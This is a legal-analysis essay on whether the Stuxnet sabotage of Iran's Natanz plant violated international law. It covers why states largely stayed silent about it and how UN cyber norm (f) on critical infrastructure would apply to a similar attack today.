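Spying is a major reason for the dispute. Governments routinely break into foreign computers to collect intelligence, and no rule of international law specifically forbids it. A strict rule of sovereignty could make many of these intrusions illegal. Brown and Poellet argue that states have tolerated espionage for so long that it has become an exception to sovereignty. They think most cyber operations short of force should be treated the same way, partly because victims often cannot distinguish them from espionage. On their account, a state may even keep a hidden presence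 in another country's industrial control systems. Among operations short of force, they would rule out only serious disruption of financial systems and interference with the command and control of nuclear weapons.

This argument does little to justify Stuxnet. A government can tolerate someone copying a plant's plans without having to tolerate someone breaking the plant's machines, and Brown and Poellet treat physical destruction differently. But the argument shows why a government with a large hacking program might resist a general rule even if it thought sabotage was wrong.

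The dispute is also hard to settle by custom, because states keep most of their cyber operations secret. When officials do discuss the law, they often leave their position open. Koh said that states "must take into account" each other's sovereignty, but he did not say whether they may consider it and then go ahead anyway. *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, the 2017 sequel, is more definite and devotes Rule 4 to violations of sovereignty. However, according to its introduction, its contents should be taken only as the experts' opinions, so it does not represent the views of governments that disagree.

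Nobody seriously disputes the ban on intervention. A state may not coerce another in matters the other is entitled to decide, such as its economic system or foreign policy. Chatham House counts nuclear and energy policy among these matters, and thinks an operation that curtailed a state's ability to decide how to use its nuclear resources could easily be coercive.

It is less clear that Stuxnet coerced Iran. Coercion usually means pressing a government to change its mind, but Langner thinks the attackers wanted Iran's engineers to blame themselves for the failures, and a government can't give in to pressure it doesn't know about. Chatham House's broader reading avoids this problem because it also covers operations that take away a government's choice. A second problem is that the UN Security Council had demanded that Iran stop enriching uranium, so perhaps enrichment was no longer Iran's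 decision alone. Neither problem arises if Stuxnet was a use of force, because the Tallinn experts regarded all force as coercive.

### Could a government justify it?

Even if Stuxnet was a use of force, or at least broke some other rule of international law, a government might still argue that it was self-defense, a countermeasure or enforcement of the Security Council's demands.

Israel has the most natural claim to self-defense, because Iran's leaders were openly hostile to it and a nuclear weapon could have devastated it. But Article 51 of the Charter allows self-defense "if an armed attack occurs," and Iran had not attacked with a nuclear weapon or even built one. Some lawyers conclude that a state must always wait for the attack, but the Tallinn experts all accepted that a state may act first when an attack is imminent. The classic formula comes from US Secretary of State Daniel Webster,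 who wrote in 1842 that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation."

Most of the experts preferred a looser standard, under which a state may act in its last window of opportunity to defend itself, even if the attack is still some time away, but only once the attacker is clearly committed to launching it. For example, a government that learns that a neighbor will blow up its main oil pipeline in two weeks does not have to wait until the last day.

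The attack on Natanz does not meet even this standard. The plant was making low-enriched uranium, and Iran would have needed to enrich it much further, build a weapon and then decide to use it. An Israeli official might reply that the last window closes when Iran gets the bomb, even if Iran has not decided to use it, because it may be impossible to stop a nuclear attack after that. But this argument treats acquiring a weapon as a commitment to fire it, and it would let any state attack a rival that was about to become dangerous. The experts considered such preventive strikes unlawful when the other side lacks either the means or the intent to attack.

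States must also report measures of self-defense to the Security Council immediately, and nobody reported Stuxnet. Failing to report would not cancel a right of self-defense that otherwise existed, but it makes it harder to believe that the attackers were relying on one. The operation's restraint counts in their favor, since self-defense must be proportionate and Hollis suggests that Israel may have seen Stuxnet as a substitute for bombing. But proportionality cannot make up for the lack of an imminent attack.

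A countermeasure must respond to an earlier wrong by the other state. The governments could cite Iran's breaches of its inspection agreement with the IAEA and its refusal to stop enriching when the Security Council told it to. Iran replies that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives it an "inalienable right" to civilian nuclear energy. Normally, only a state injured by the wrong may take countermeasures. It must first call on the other state to stop, keep its response proportionate and, as far as possible, choose measures that it can later undo.

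The countermeasures defense fails if Stuxnet was a use of force, because countermeasures may not involve force. A minority of the Tallinn experts would allow limited force in response to hostile acts that fall short of an armed attack. They followed an opinion by Bruno Simma, a judge at the International Court of Justice, in a case that arose from attacks on shipping. Justifying force in response to a breach of inspection rules would go far beyond that position.

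If Stuxnet was not force, the defense is arguable but still weak. Breaking a rotor is irreversible. Iran could hardly return to compliance in response to a measure it mistook for bad workmanship. Israel would also struggle to show that a breach of the Non-Proliferation Treaty had injured it, because it never joined the treaty.

The Security Council could have made Stuxnet lawful by authorizing it. The Tallinn experts wrote that if a state is developing nuclear weapons, ignores the Council's demands and withstands economic sanctions, the Council could authorize cyber operations to disrupt the weapons program. The attackers would describe Iran in much the same way, but the Council never authorized such operations. It imposed sanctions on Iran under Article 41, which covers only measures without armed force. Hollis raised the possibility that one of these resolutions might cover an operation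 like Stuxnet but did not have time to check. The difficulty is that the Council chooses the measures, so a government that thinks they are too weak is not free to add its own.

### The rule on nuclear sites in wartime

Another objection to Stuxnet comes from the law of armed conflict. Lasley (2025) connects Stuxnet with the wartime duty not to attack installations containing dangerous forces. The main text, Article 56 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, protects dams, dykes and "nuclear electrical generating stations" from any attack that may release dangerous forces and cause severe losses among civilians. The protection applies even to a military objective, meaning a site that contributes effectively to military action and whose destruction would offer a definite military advantage.

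Article 56 fits Natanz poorly. It applies only in armed conflict, and Hollis sees significant hurdles to showing that there was one. Natanz is also not one of the three kinds of installation the article names, because it generates no electricity. Iran's nuclear power station at Bushehr would fit much better.

Hollis worried that anyone who makes centrifuges destroy themselves must know that nuclear material could escape and kill people. A reader replied that Article 56 applies only if the losses would be severe, and that a limited release inside a plant would be unlikely to cause such losses. The reader seems to be right about Natanz, because the centrifuges there held gas at very low pressure and the plant had no reactor core that could melt down.

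Finally, neither the United States nor Israel has joined the protocol, so Article 56 would bind them only if it were also customary law. Several of Hollis's readers doubted that it was, and one pointed out that the rule in the Red Cross's study of customary law requires only "particular care" around such sites. Hollis conceded that he had assumed customary status for the sake of the analysis.

If there had been an armed conflict, the attackers would have had to show that Natanz was a military objective and that they had not struck civilian property indiscriminately. Stuxnet's spread to computers around the world seems to count against them on the second point. But Hollis noted that it did not appear to have affected other industrial systems as it did Iran's, and he thought its designers had been quite careful to avoid that.

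## Why did states say so little about Stuxnet, and what does their silence prove?

Governments said little about Stuxnet in public, and even less about whether it was legal. Iran first denied that the malware had done any damage, then admitted some, and apparently took about a decade to blame the United States and Israel in a letter to the UN Security Council. Russia warned of a nuclear accident. No other government is known to have protested at the time. This silence is weak evidence that states consider such sabotage lawful, although some of them may have learned from it that they could get away with it.

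### What governments said

Iranian officials at first claimed to have found the worm before it could have any effect, according to CBS News' *Iran Confirms Stuxnet Worm Halted Centrifuges*. Brown and Poellet quote the deputy head of Iran's atomic energy organization, who said that most foreign reports about Stuxnet were meant to worry people in the region and delay the opening of the nuclear power station at Bushehr. The opening was delayed, and Iran blamed unspecified "technical reasons."

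President Ahmadinejad abandoned this line on November 29, 2010, when he admitted that hostile software had caused problems for some centrifuges. It was Iran's first such admission, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran says nuclear sites affected by Stuxnet virus*. He did not name Stuxnet or a government. "They did a bad thing," he told reporters, but he said Iran's experts had since solved the problem.

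On the same day, attackers in Tehran killed the physicist Majid Shahriari and seriously injured another, Fereydoun Abbasi. Eleven days later, Iran's UN ambassador wrote to the Secretary-General and the Security Council about them (Iran's Mission to the UN, *Identical letters dated 10 December 2010*, 2010). He called the attacks terrorism, blamed "certain quarters" that wanted to disrupt Iran's nuclear program, and asked whether the world was entering an era in which any unlawful measure against such programs was allowed. He did not mention software or centrifuges, although his president had just told the press about both.

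Iran was willing to take covert operations to the Security Council. After an American RQ-170 spy drone entered its airspace in 2011, Iran's Mission to the UN sent *Identical letters dated 8 December 2011* (2011). The French text calls the flight an act of hostility and a flagrant violation of international law, and asks for condemnation. One would expect a similar letter about Stuxnet.

Abbasi recovered and became head of the atomic energy organization. He mentioned Stuxnet when he addressed the IAEA's General Conference in September 2012, but he did not say who was behind it, although the *New York Times* had named two governments three months earlier. His speech, *Statement of H.E Dr. Fereydoun Abbasi* (Abbasi, 2012), criticized the IAEA for publishing the number of centrifuges and the amount of enriched uranium after acts of sabotage, because saboteurs could read the reports too.

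Some Iranian officials were blunter in the press. In April 2011, Gholamreza Jalali, who ran Iran's civil defense organization, blamed the United States and Israel. But there is no sign that Iran ever sent the Security Council a separate complaint about Stuxnet. It came closest on April 12, 2021, when Foreign Minister Javad Zarif wrote to the Secretary-General about new sabotage at Natanz and asked him to circulate the letter to the Council. In the letter, Iran's Foreign Ministry (2021) described Stuxnet as a joint US-Israeli operation. Zarif gave UN document numbers for three earlier complaints about the killing of scientists but none for a complaint about Stuxnet, which suggests that no such complaint existed.

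Iran has been more direct since then. In November 2021, Iran's Mission to the UN blamed the two governments for attacking Iran's critical infrastructure with Stuxnet, in its *EoV on Draft Resolution on ICTs in the context of international security* (2021). The mission's *Statement On Thematic Discussions* uses the phrase "internationally wrongful acts" and lists Stuxnet first among cyberattacks on Iran.

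Russia was the exception to the early silence. On January 26, 2011, its ambassador to NATO, Dmitry Rogozin, said the virus could have caused "a new Chernobyl" at Bushehr, which Russia had helped to build. He urged NATO to join Moscow in investigating who had released it, the Associated Press (2011) reported. He also said the virus had made centrifuges at Bushehr spin out of control, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says Stuxnet Could Have Caused New Chernobyl* (2011), but Bushehr is a power reactor and does not enrich uranium. The Chernobyl warning was exaggerated, since Stuxnet's sabotage routines stayed inactive without equipment like that at Natanz. As reported, Rogozin was complaining about safety and did not say that anyone had used force against Iran.

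IAEA inspectors reported in November 2010 that Iran had temporarily stopped enriching uranium at Natanz, but they did not say why. The Institute for Science and International Security speculated in its *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* (2010) that Stuxnet was responsible. Abbasi later accused IAEA staff of indifference to "nuclear terrorism."

The silence of China and the European governments is less certain. By mid-2011, lawyers had noticed that China and India, like Russia, had not called Stuxnet an illegal use of force, and no European government is known to have done so. But a lack of known statements is weaker evidence than Iran's letter of December 2010, in which Iran discussed a closely related subject without mentioning Stuxnet. A spokesperson may have given an answer that nobody translated, and diplomats may have protested in private.

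Even the *New York Times* report of June 2012 seems to have changed little. In *Stuxnet and Flame*, written just after the report, Segal predicted that Chinese and Russian diplomats would lecture their American counterparts about hypocrisy, and that US relations with India, Brazil and South Africa would suffer more. He had some basis for the first prediction, because a Chinese official had told him the previous year that Washington preferred norms to treaties to keep its freedom of action.

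### Why they said so little

Governments rarely explain why they stay silent, so outsiders have to guess. One obvious possibility is that nobody could prove who was behind Stuxnet. *The Sound of Silence* (Sander 2019) points out that when Iran's centrifuges began to fail, Iran could not tell at first whether somebody had attacked the plant or its own staff had made mistakes. By late 2010 it knew about the software but had only circumstantial evidence of who had written it.

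That is a good reason not to accuse the United States, but a government can condemn an act without naming a culprit. Iran did so after the attacks on its physicists, and Rogozin asked for an investigation because the culprit was supposedly unknown. James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, claims that most nations had concluded that the United States was responsible before the press said so. *In Defense of Stuxnet* (Lewis, 2012) offers no evidence for this, but the claim is plausible.

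Iran probably cared more about hiding the damage. To show that Stuxnet was a use of force, Iran would have had to say how many rotors had broken, which would have embarrassed the program and let the attackers learn which methods worked. Abbasi's speech supports this explanation because he objected to the IAEA publishing this kind of information. His claim that the attackers had learned from the same reports that they had failed also supports it, because a government that says an attack failed is badly placed to demand redress.

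Other governments may have sympathized with the aim. By the time Rogozin spoke, the Security Council had imposed four sets of sanctions on Iran for refusing to stop enriching uranium. Lewis thinks it would be strange to object to an operation against such a program when it killed nobody and caused no collateral damage. He is an American analyst defending an operation attributed to his own country, so his view is better evidence of opinion in Washington than in Beijing or Brasília.

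It is hard to tell whether states kept quiet out of sympathy or relief. Lewis lists the alternatives to Stuxnet as sabotage teams, air strikes, missiles or even occupation, all of which carried a greater risk of casualties and escalation. A European foreign minister who feared an Israeli air raid in 2010 might well have been glad to learn that Stuxnet had broken centrifuges, but no government is on record as saying so.

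States may also have wanted to keep the option of using such weapons themselves. Lewis estimates that about forty states had or were acquiring military cyber capabilities in 2012, and that perhaps five (the United States, Britain, Israel, Russia and China) could cause physical destruction through industrial control systems. Glennon (2013) argues in *The Dark Future of International Cybersecurity Regulation* that states will not accept limits on these kinds of weapons because they keep their capabilities secret. No state can tell whether it is ahead or behind, so none can know whether a ban would help or hurt it.

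This explanation fits most of the major cyber powers but not Russia, which had proposed international limits on such weapons in 1998 and was the only one of those powers to complain. Lewis suspects that Russia wanted to stigmatize a technology in which the United States was ahead. The explanation also does not account for the silence of countries with no such weapons to protect. Many of them probably had no particular motive for staying silent, since Iran had not asked them to condemn anything and governments do not usually volunteer legal opinions about other countries' disputes.

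### The comparison with Osirak

States did respond to an earlier Israeli attack on a nuclear site. On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Iraq complained to the Security Council. On June 19 the Council, including the United States, unanimously adopted Resolution 487, strongly condemning the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and finding that Iraq was entitled to redress. The Council did not impose sanctions, but Iran cited the condemnation in June 2025, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites, according to The New Region's *Iran urges UN to ‘condemn’ Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites* (2025).

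It is tempting to conclude that states condemn bombs and tolerate code. But the two cases also differ in other ways:

| | Osirak, 1981 | Stuxnet, exposed 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | Israel acknowledged the attack | No state has acknowledged it |
| Known deaths | Eleven | None |
| Complaint to the Council | Within days | None known at the time |
| Council's position on the program | No order to stop | Repeated demands to stop enriching |
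| Veto | No permanent member had taken part | The press named a permanent member in 2012 |

Any of these differences might explain why there was no resolution. If the United States was involved, its veto alone would have been enough to block one, though states could still have criticized the attack in speeches. In Resolution 487, the Council noted that Israel had acknowledged responsibility, but it could not have said the same of any state after Stuxnet. The comparison therefore does not show how states would have reacted if, say, Israel had announced in 2010 that it had destroyed 1,000 centrifuges with software. It does show that states may condemn an attack on a nuclear program they dislike, because few governments in 1981 wanted Saddam Hussein to have a bomb.

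### Did silence make such sabotage lawful?

Brown and Poellet argue that when one state harms another and the victim says nothing officially, its silence can be evidence that the conduct does not violate international law. They add that the more often states let something pass without serious protest, the more likely it is to become accepted as lawful. They find the lack of protest over cyber operations remarkable, and suggest that Iran may have kept quiet because it thought international law did not prohibit Stuxnet.

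The International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions on custom are stricter, because under them silence counts only if states were in a position to react and the circumstances called for a reaction.

Nobody was in a position to react before June 2010, because nobody outside the operation knew that Stuxnet existed. Between then and June 2012, governments knew about the malware but not for certain who had made it, so they could have condemned the act but could hardly have rejected a particular state's claim to be entitled to it. After the *New York Times* report, they had two named suspects. They could also have gone to the Security Council, as Albania did in September 2022 when it accused Iran of a cyberattack. (Iran's UN mission rejected the accusation in its *Letter dated 10 September 2022* (2022).) So most states probably met the first condition from 2012 on, if they were willing to rely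 on a newspaper report.

The second condition is harder to meet. The circumstances clearly called for a reaction from Iran, since the equipment was Iranian. For other states, the main test in the Commission's commentary is whether the practice affected their own interests or rights. Most owners of infected computers abroad only had to remove Stuxnet, so Indonesia, for example, had little reason to treat it as an injury. Any state may object to an illegal use of force against another, but its silence does not count as agreement just because it could have objected. Inferring agreement from the silence of third states would be especially odd when Iran was telling everyone that the damage was slight.

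The argument therefore rests mostly on Iran's silence, which didn't last. Iran has since set out its view of the law in a 2020 declaration and called the Stuxnet attacks wrongful at the UN. A complaint made ten years late may look opportunistic, but it still makes it hard to maintain that Iran accepted the operation as lawful. Iran's wish to hide the damage is a better explanation for the delay.

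Secrecy is a further problem because custom grows out of what states do openly and claim a right to do. In its commentary, the Commission doubts that confidential conduct can contribute to custom before somebody reveals it. In 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice similarly said that a state's reliance on a new right might help to change the law if other states shared its view, but it found that the states that had intervened abroad had not claimed such a right. Whoever made Stuxnet has not claimed one either. Even Brown and Poellet accept that an event has no value as a precedent while its author remains unknown.

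The United States openly claimed the 2025 bombing of Natanz. In the US Mission to the UN's *Letter dated 27 June 2025* (2025), it reported its air strikes on Natanz and two other sites under Article 51 and called them collective self-defense. Iran's Mission to the UN, in its *Letter dated 30 June 2025* (2025), rejected the justification and referred to ten letters it had already sent that month. Lawyers can argue about which side was right because both stated their positions. No state made such a claim about Stuxnet, so other governments had none to accept or reject.

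Finally, the UN Charter bans the use of force, and a few years of silence about one operation cannot repeal a treaty. At most, the silence could influence how states interpret the word "force." As early as 2011, some lawyers saw signs of this and suggested that the major powers were quietly raising the threshold at which a cyber operation counts as force, so that they could do by computer what they would denounce if done with explosives. The suggestion was reasonable, but silence about a single case could not establish it, because that silence had so many other possible explanations.

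States' responses to other cyber operations are better evidence that they tolerate spying and temporary disruption than that they accept the destruction of machinery. Brown and Poellet count about twelve years of known operations before their article, starting with intrusions into US government and university computers in 1998, and note that no state had accused another of an illegal use of force by cyber means. They also cite a report that the CIA blew up a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982 with sabotaged software and that Moscow never complained, but that story is disputed. Most of the other operations on their list were espionage or temporary disruption.

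States may also punish an operation without discussing the law. After hackers destroyed data at Sony Pictures in 2014, the United States blamed North Korea and imposed sanctions, but President Obama called the attack "cyber vandalism," a term with no clear legal meaning. Sander argues that such silences differ in subject, scope and motive, and that observers should not automatically judge them harshly. A government may avoid legal language because it wants flexibility, is unsure of the facts, or fears legitimizing another government's repressive practices. Because there are so many possible motives, silence alone is weak evidence of consent.

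States' silence can change expectations even if it doesn't change the law. An official considering a similar operation will see that the states suspected of Stuxnet faced no resolution, no sanctions and hardly any public criticism. The official may then go ahead, even though the weak response proves nothing about whether the operation is legal. Glennon thinks states are likely to tolerate small, anonymous attacks because the harm builds gradually and there is nobody to punish.

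### Iran's suspected retaliation

Iran may have responded with cyber operations. In August 2012, malware called Shamoon erased data from about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, though oil production continued. From late 2011 to mid-2013, attackers flooded the websites of American banks with traffic, which at times kept customers out of their accounts. These attacks were heaviest from September 2012. Iran denied involvement in both campaigns.

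The evidence of Iran's role is stronger for the bank attacks than for the Aramco attack. In 2016 US prosecutors charged seven Iranians and said the companies they worked for were acting for the Iranian government, including the Revolutionary Guards. The case has not come to trial, so no court has tested the evidence. Many experts also suspect Iran of the Aramco attack, but Sander notes that, as of 2019, neither Saudi Arabia nor Qatar, where Shamoon was also used, had publicly blamed anyone.

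Motive is less certain. The best evidence is a US National Security Agency memo from April 2013, which Edward Snowden leaked and *The Intercept* published in 2015. According to the memo, intercepted communications indicated that the bank attacks were retaliation for Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector. Those activities would include Stuxnet but might also include other sabotage. The memo connects the Aramco attack to a similar attack on Iran's own oil industry in April 2012, from which the agency thought Iran had learned.

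The groups that claimed the attacks gave different reasons. One accused the Saudi government of crimes in Syria and Bahrain, and the other demanded the removal of an American film that insulted the Prophet Muhammad. These may have been pretexts, but Iran also had grievances other than Stuxnet in 2012, including new American and European sanctions on its banks and oil exports. Lewis describes Stuxnet as one episode in a covert conflict between Iran and the United States that had already lasted more than thirty years. It is reasonable to call the bank attacks probable retaliation for a campaign that included Stuxnet, but the link between Stuxnet and the Aramco attack is mostly conjecture.

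Even if both operations were retaliation, they would not make up for Iran's lack of protest. Before taking countermeasures, a state must call on the wrongdoer to stop, and it may act only against that wrongdoer. Nobody has seriously accused Saudi Arabia of making Stuxnet. Iran also cannot deny the operations and still rely on them as a public statement that Stuxnet was illegal.

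## What does the UN norm on critical infrastructure forbid, and how do states read it?

Under norm (f), a state should not intentionally damage critical infrastructure by digital means if doing so would breach its obligations under international law. That condition makes the norm narrower than many diplomats' descriptions of it suggest. The United States had proposed a version without the condition. Because it was included, nobody can say whether the norm covers an operation like Stuxnet without first settling the legal questions that governments avoided after 2010.

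### Where the norm came from

The norm began as an American proposal. In May 2015 Secretary of State John Kerry called in a Seoul speech for broad agreement on responsible behavior in cyberspace. The same month Christopher Painter, the State Department's coordinator for cyber issues, sent a Senate subcommittee four norms that Washington wanted states to observe in peacetime. According to Just Security's *“International Cyber Stability” and the UN Group of Governmental Experts*, the first was against damaging critical infrastructure. The others covered protecting computer emergency teams, helping with investigations, and not stealing trade secrets to benefit a country's own companies. The United States apparently proposed the first three to the GGE. The trade secrets norm is not among the eleven the group adopted.

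The GGE's experts met four times between July 2014 and June 2015. They came from twenty states, including all five permanent members of the Security Council and Israel, which sent Iddo Moed of its Foreign Ministry. The United States and Israel, which the press had named as the makers of Stuxnet, therefore helped write the norm, while Iran, whose centrifuges Stuxnet had damaged, had no expert in the group. James Lewis, who had defended Stuxnet in print three years earlier, was one of the group's two advisers from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. The imbalance is less serious than it looks, because the UN chose the states for geographical balance and more than 170 other members had no seat either.

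The experts found it harder to agree on international law than on the norms. Michele Markoff, the American expert, wrote that a few key states had contested stronger statements on how the law applies. Just Security cites a press report that named Russia, China, Pakistan, Malaysia and Belarus. Markoff claimed that the report affirmed the right of self-defense, but the text published by the United Nations is vaguer. In it, the experts noted an "inherent right of States to take measures consistent with international law" and mentioned neither self-defense nor Article 51. Lewis called this part of the report "workaround language." The vagueness matters for norm (f) because the norm's scope depends on international law that the experts could not agree to spell out.

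The General Assembly endorsed the report in resolution 70/237. Iran had no part in the drafting, but it did not force a vote on the resolution.

### The wording

The experts kept most of the American text. In the table, ICT stands for information and communications technologies.

| Element | US draft, May 2015 | Norm (f), as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| The state's role | "conduct or knowingly support" | unchanged |
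| Means | "online activity" | "ICT activity" |
| Legal condition | none | "contrary to its obligations under international law" |
| First kind of harm | "intentionally damages critical infrastructure" | unchanged |
| Second kind of harm | "otherwise impairs the use of critical infrastructure" | "otherwise impairs the use and operation of critical infrastructure" |
| Purpose of the infrastructure | "to provide services to the public" | unchanged |

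A state can violate the norm by attacking or by knowingly supporting an attacker. The experts did not define support, which could mean money, malware, a list of targets or perhaps just protection from arrest. Support may cover more than the rules of legal attribution do, under which a state is responsible for private hackers mainly when it instructs, directs or controls them. If a government gives a hacker group destructive software and lets the group pick its own targets, the attacks may not legally count as the government's own, but the government has still supported them. It may also have broken the law by helping. In Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice held that arming and training the contra rebels was unlawful, although it did not attribute the rebels' abuses to the United States.

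Because of the word "knowingly" in the critical infrastructure norm, a government does not violate it if it does not know what is happening on a rented server in its capital. Once the government finds out, norm (c) becomes relevant. Under that norm, states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts by digital means.

Norm (f) covers only digital means. A state that destroys a power station with cruise missiles does not violate it, though the attack may violate the UN Charter.

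The damage must be intentional, so accidents do not count. It is less clear whether the experts meant to include side effects that an attacker expects but does not want. For example, an intelligence agency might release malware to wreck one factory, knowing that it will probably spread to hospitals. Many legal systems would treat near-certain harm as intended, but the 2015 report gives no guidance on this.

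The second kind of harm, impairing the "use and operation" of infrastructure, covers disruption without lasting damage, and should also cover corrupted data that makes a plant run wrongly. "Intentionally" appears before "damages" but is not repeated before "impairs," so a literal reader could argue that even unintended impairment counts. That reading is not safe to rely on, because "otherwise" suggests that the drafters saw damage as one form of impairment and meant the intent requirement to apply to both.

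The norm does not cover spying, such as copying a network diagram, because it neither damages nor impairs anything. It also seems not to cover an intruder who has installed a backdoor in a power grid but not yet used it, because the grid still works, though its operators may find the intrusion as alarming as an attack.

### Does the legal condition make the norm pointless?

Critics can object that the norm only repeats existing legal prohibitions. Grigsby (2015) made a similar complaint in *The 2015 GGE Report*, soon after the UN published the text. He found it hard to see what the norm clarified, since the UN Charter's ban on the use of force already covered disruptive and destructive cyber operations.

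Norm (f) is redundant because it prohibits damage that a separate body of law already prohibits. People sometimes call it circular, but it would be circular only if it defined illegal damage as damage that violates the norm. Its main weakness is that states disagree about what the underlying law contains, so they disagree about what conduct the norm covers.

If one state's hackers switched off the electricity in another's capital for an hour on a mild evening and broke nothing, France would probably consider the blackout unlawful, and therefore a violation of norm (f), because it regards sovereignty as a binding rule. Britain recognizes no separate rule of sovereignty, so it would have to find a more specific wrong, such as coercive intervention. If it found none, it would conclude that the norm did not apply, and both governments could still sincerely claim to support it.

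The condition also appears, in a general form, in paragraph 10 of the United Nations report, where the experts made clear that norms are not meant to rule out otherwise lawful conduct. Paragraph 10 applies to all eleven norms, so it would have covered the American draft too. It is therefore puzzling that the experts repeated the point in norm (f). They did not repeat it in norm (k), which says that states should not harm another state's computer emergency teams.

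The most likely explanation is that critical infrastructure is a far larger category than emergency teams, and governments wanted to make sure they kept the right to strike some of it in a war or in self-defense. This is a guess, because the group negotiated in private and its report does not record who asked for the clause. Any government with military hackers, including the US government, had a reason to want it.

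Paragraph 10 may also work differently from the clause in norm (f). A voluntary norm does not legally prohibit anything, so a state can respect paragraph 10 and still regard some lawful acts as irresponsible. On that reading, harming an emergency team violates norm (k) even if no law forbids it. Norm (f) does not allow this reading because its terms cover only unlawful acts.

The norm does add something as a political statement. The EU gave an example in July 2026, recorded in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an unofficial transcript made by speech recognition. International law prohibits states from using ransomware (malware that locks data until the victim pays) to interfere coercively in other states' affairs. The EU said the norms make clear that states should not use such tools to disrupt critical infrastructure. The norm is much easier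 to apply to a real incident than the legal rule, because nobody has to prove coercion.

It is easier partly because the EU left out the legal condition. The GGE's own summary of its report also omits the condition, and Costa Rica omitted it at the same meeting when it spoke of areas that states must refrain from targeting. In effect, there are two versions of norm (f), the one that states adopted and a broader one that they use in speeches. An accused government's lawyers will rely on the adopted version, so the broader one is useful mainly for criticizing governments in public.

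### Would the norm cover an attack like Stuxnet?

The attacks on Natanz did not violate norm (f), because they took place years before it existed. The norm would be in place if a state carried out the same operation against the same plant today.

The attack would be digital and intended to damage centrifuges. Iran would decide whether the plant is critical infrastructure, and in 2021 its UN mission described Stuxnet as an attack on the country's critical infrastructure. The attacking state could not fairly object that Iran had never announced this in advance, because the norm does not require an announcement. The United States would find it hard to dispute that such a plant counts, since its own list of critical sectors includes nuclear facilities and the defense industry.

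The words "services to the public" are harder to apply. Unlike a waterworks, an enrichment plant does not supply the public directly. Iran could say that it enriches uranium to fuel power stations, but its one nuclear power station, at Bushehr, has run on Russian fuel. If the norm protected only infrastructure that serves the public, it would probably not cover Natanz.

Iran has the better grammatical argument here. The term "critical infrastructure" appears twice in the norm, after "damages" and after "impairs the use and operation of," and the reference to public services follows only the second. The natural reading is that states should not damage any critical infrastructure, and should not impair its use to serve the public. Broken centrifuge rotors would be enough under the first half. If the code had made the centrifuges run inefficiently for a month without damaging them, only the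 second half could apply, and Iran would have to identify a public service that had suffered.

Some later UN texts support the opposite reading. In 2021 the member states described critical infrastructure as "supporting essential services to the public," and the sectors they gave as examples, such as hospitals, banks and water, all fit that description. An attacker could therefore argue that the norm never covered a uranium plant. This argument is reasonable but weaker than Iran's, because the same text lets each state decide which of its infrastructure is critical.

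The remaining condition is that the act be contrary to the state's obligations under international law. Stuxnet was probably a use of force without a valid justification, which would meet that condition, so a repetition would probably violate the norm. But a government that considered the damage too slight to count as force, or claimed self-defense, could argue consistently with the text that norm (f) did not apply.

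The American draft of May 2015 would have left less room for this defense, because intentional damage to critical infrastructure was enough to violate it. Read literally, it forbade the kind of operation that the press had attributed to the United States. Washington may have conceded less than it appears, because Painter offered the norm for peacetime, and American officials may have assumed that it did not cover lawful operations or that Natanz was not critical infrastructure.

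### The companion norms

Several related norms cover the defense of the same infrastructure. The best known, norm (g), is about states protecting their own infrastructure. Under norm (h), a state should respond to appropriate requests for help from another state whose critical infrastructure is under attack, and to requests to curb malicious activity coming from its own territory.

Grigsby thought norm (h) was more significant than it looked. One country's emergency team could wait days for another's to answer. The G8 countries had set up a round-the-clock network against cybercrime, but many of its contacts did not pick up the phone. A norm against ignoring such calls could do some good even if states did not agree on what force or sovereignty means.

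Norms (i) and (j) concern the tools of an attack. Under norm (i), states should take reasonable steps to keep supply chains trustworthy and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools and hidden functions. Under norm (j), they should encourage people to report software flaws responsibly. Stuxnet's developers exploited unfixed flaws in Windows instead of reporting them. A government that takes norm (j) seriously has to consider whether its intelligence agencies may keep such flaws secret, although the norm only calls on states to "encourage" reporting.

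### What the later UN reports added

The original norm had the support of twenty experts and a General Assembly resolution. In 2021 the much larger OEWG adopted it almost word for word as its own recommendation, including the legal condition. It also confirmed the point in paragraph 10 and added that norms do not alter states' "obligations or rights" under international law. The rights include self-defense, so they matter here as much as the obligations.

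The same report strengthened the language around the norm. The version in UNIDIR's Cyber Policy Portal calls on states to "avoid and refrain from" uses of technology not in line with the norms. It also recognizes that private companies may own critical infrastructure and that a single system may cross several borders. The report stressed health care because the pandemic had just shown how much harm an attack on a hospital could do.

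A final GGE also reported in 2021 and explained how states should carry out each norm. According to Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm F*, carrying out norm (f) means adopting policies and laws to ensure that a state's own digital operations, and those it supports, do not harm critical infrastructure or essential services abroad. In practice, this could require a lawyer to approve an operation before the military launches it, as many armed forces already require for air strikes. This guidance is probably the most useful addition, because it gives officials something to do before an attack. But the GGE did not settle which operations the lawyer should reject.

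The OEWG's final report, which states adopted by consensus on July 11, 2025, left norm (f) unchanged. It did mention the need to secure AI systems and their training data, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The more important result was the agreement to set up a permanent UN mechanism, which Meyer (2026), in *Global Cyber Security*, counts as a major outcome of four years of talks. The General Assembly endorsed it in resolution 80/16, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

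### Who decides what is critical?

States agree that each designates its own critical infrastructure, but their designations differ widely. Grigsby counted sixteen sectors in the United States, thirteen in Japan, ten in Canada and nine in Germany. Ghana told the Global Mechanism that it had thirteen. South Africa described a functional test under its 2019 law, which treats infrastructure as critical if its operation is vital for the economy, national security, public safety and the continuous provision of essential public services.

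The American list is broad. Its "commercial facilities" sector includes casinos, campgrounds and film studios, so the hacks of the Las Vegas Sands casino company and Sony Pictures were arguably attacks on critical infrastructure. Just Security warned in 2015 that many countries would not expect this, and urged the GGE to agree on an international definition, which it never did. Grigsby concluded that, with sectors this broad, almost any destructive cyber incident will affect some critical infrastructure.

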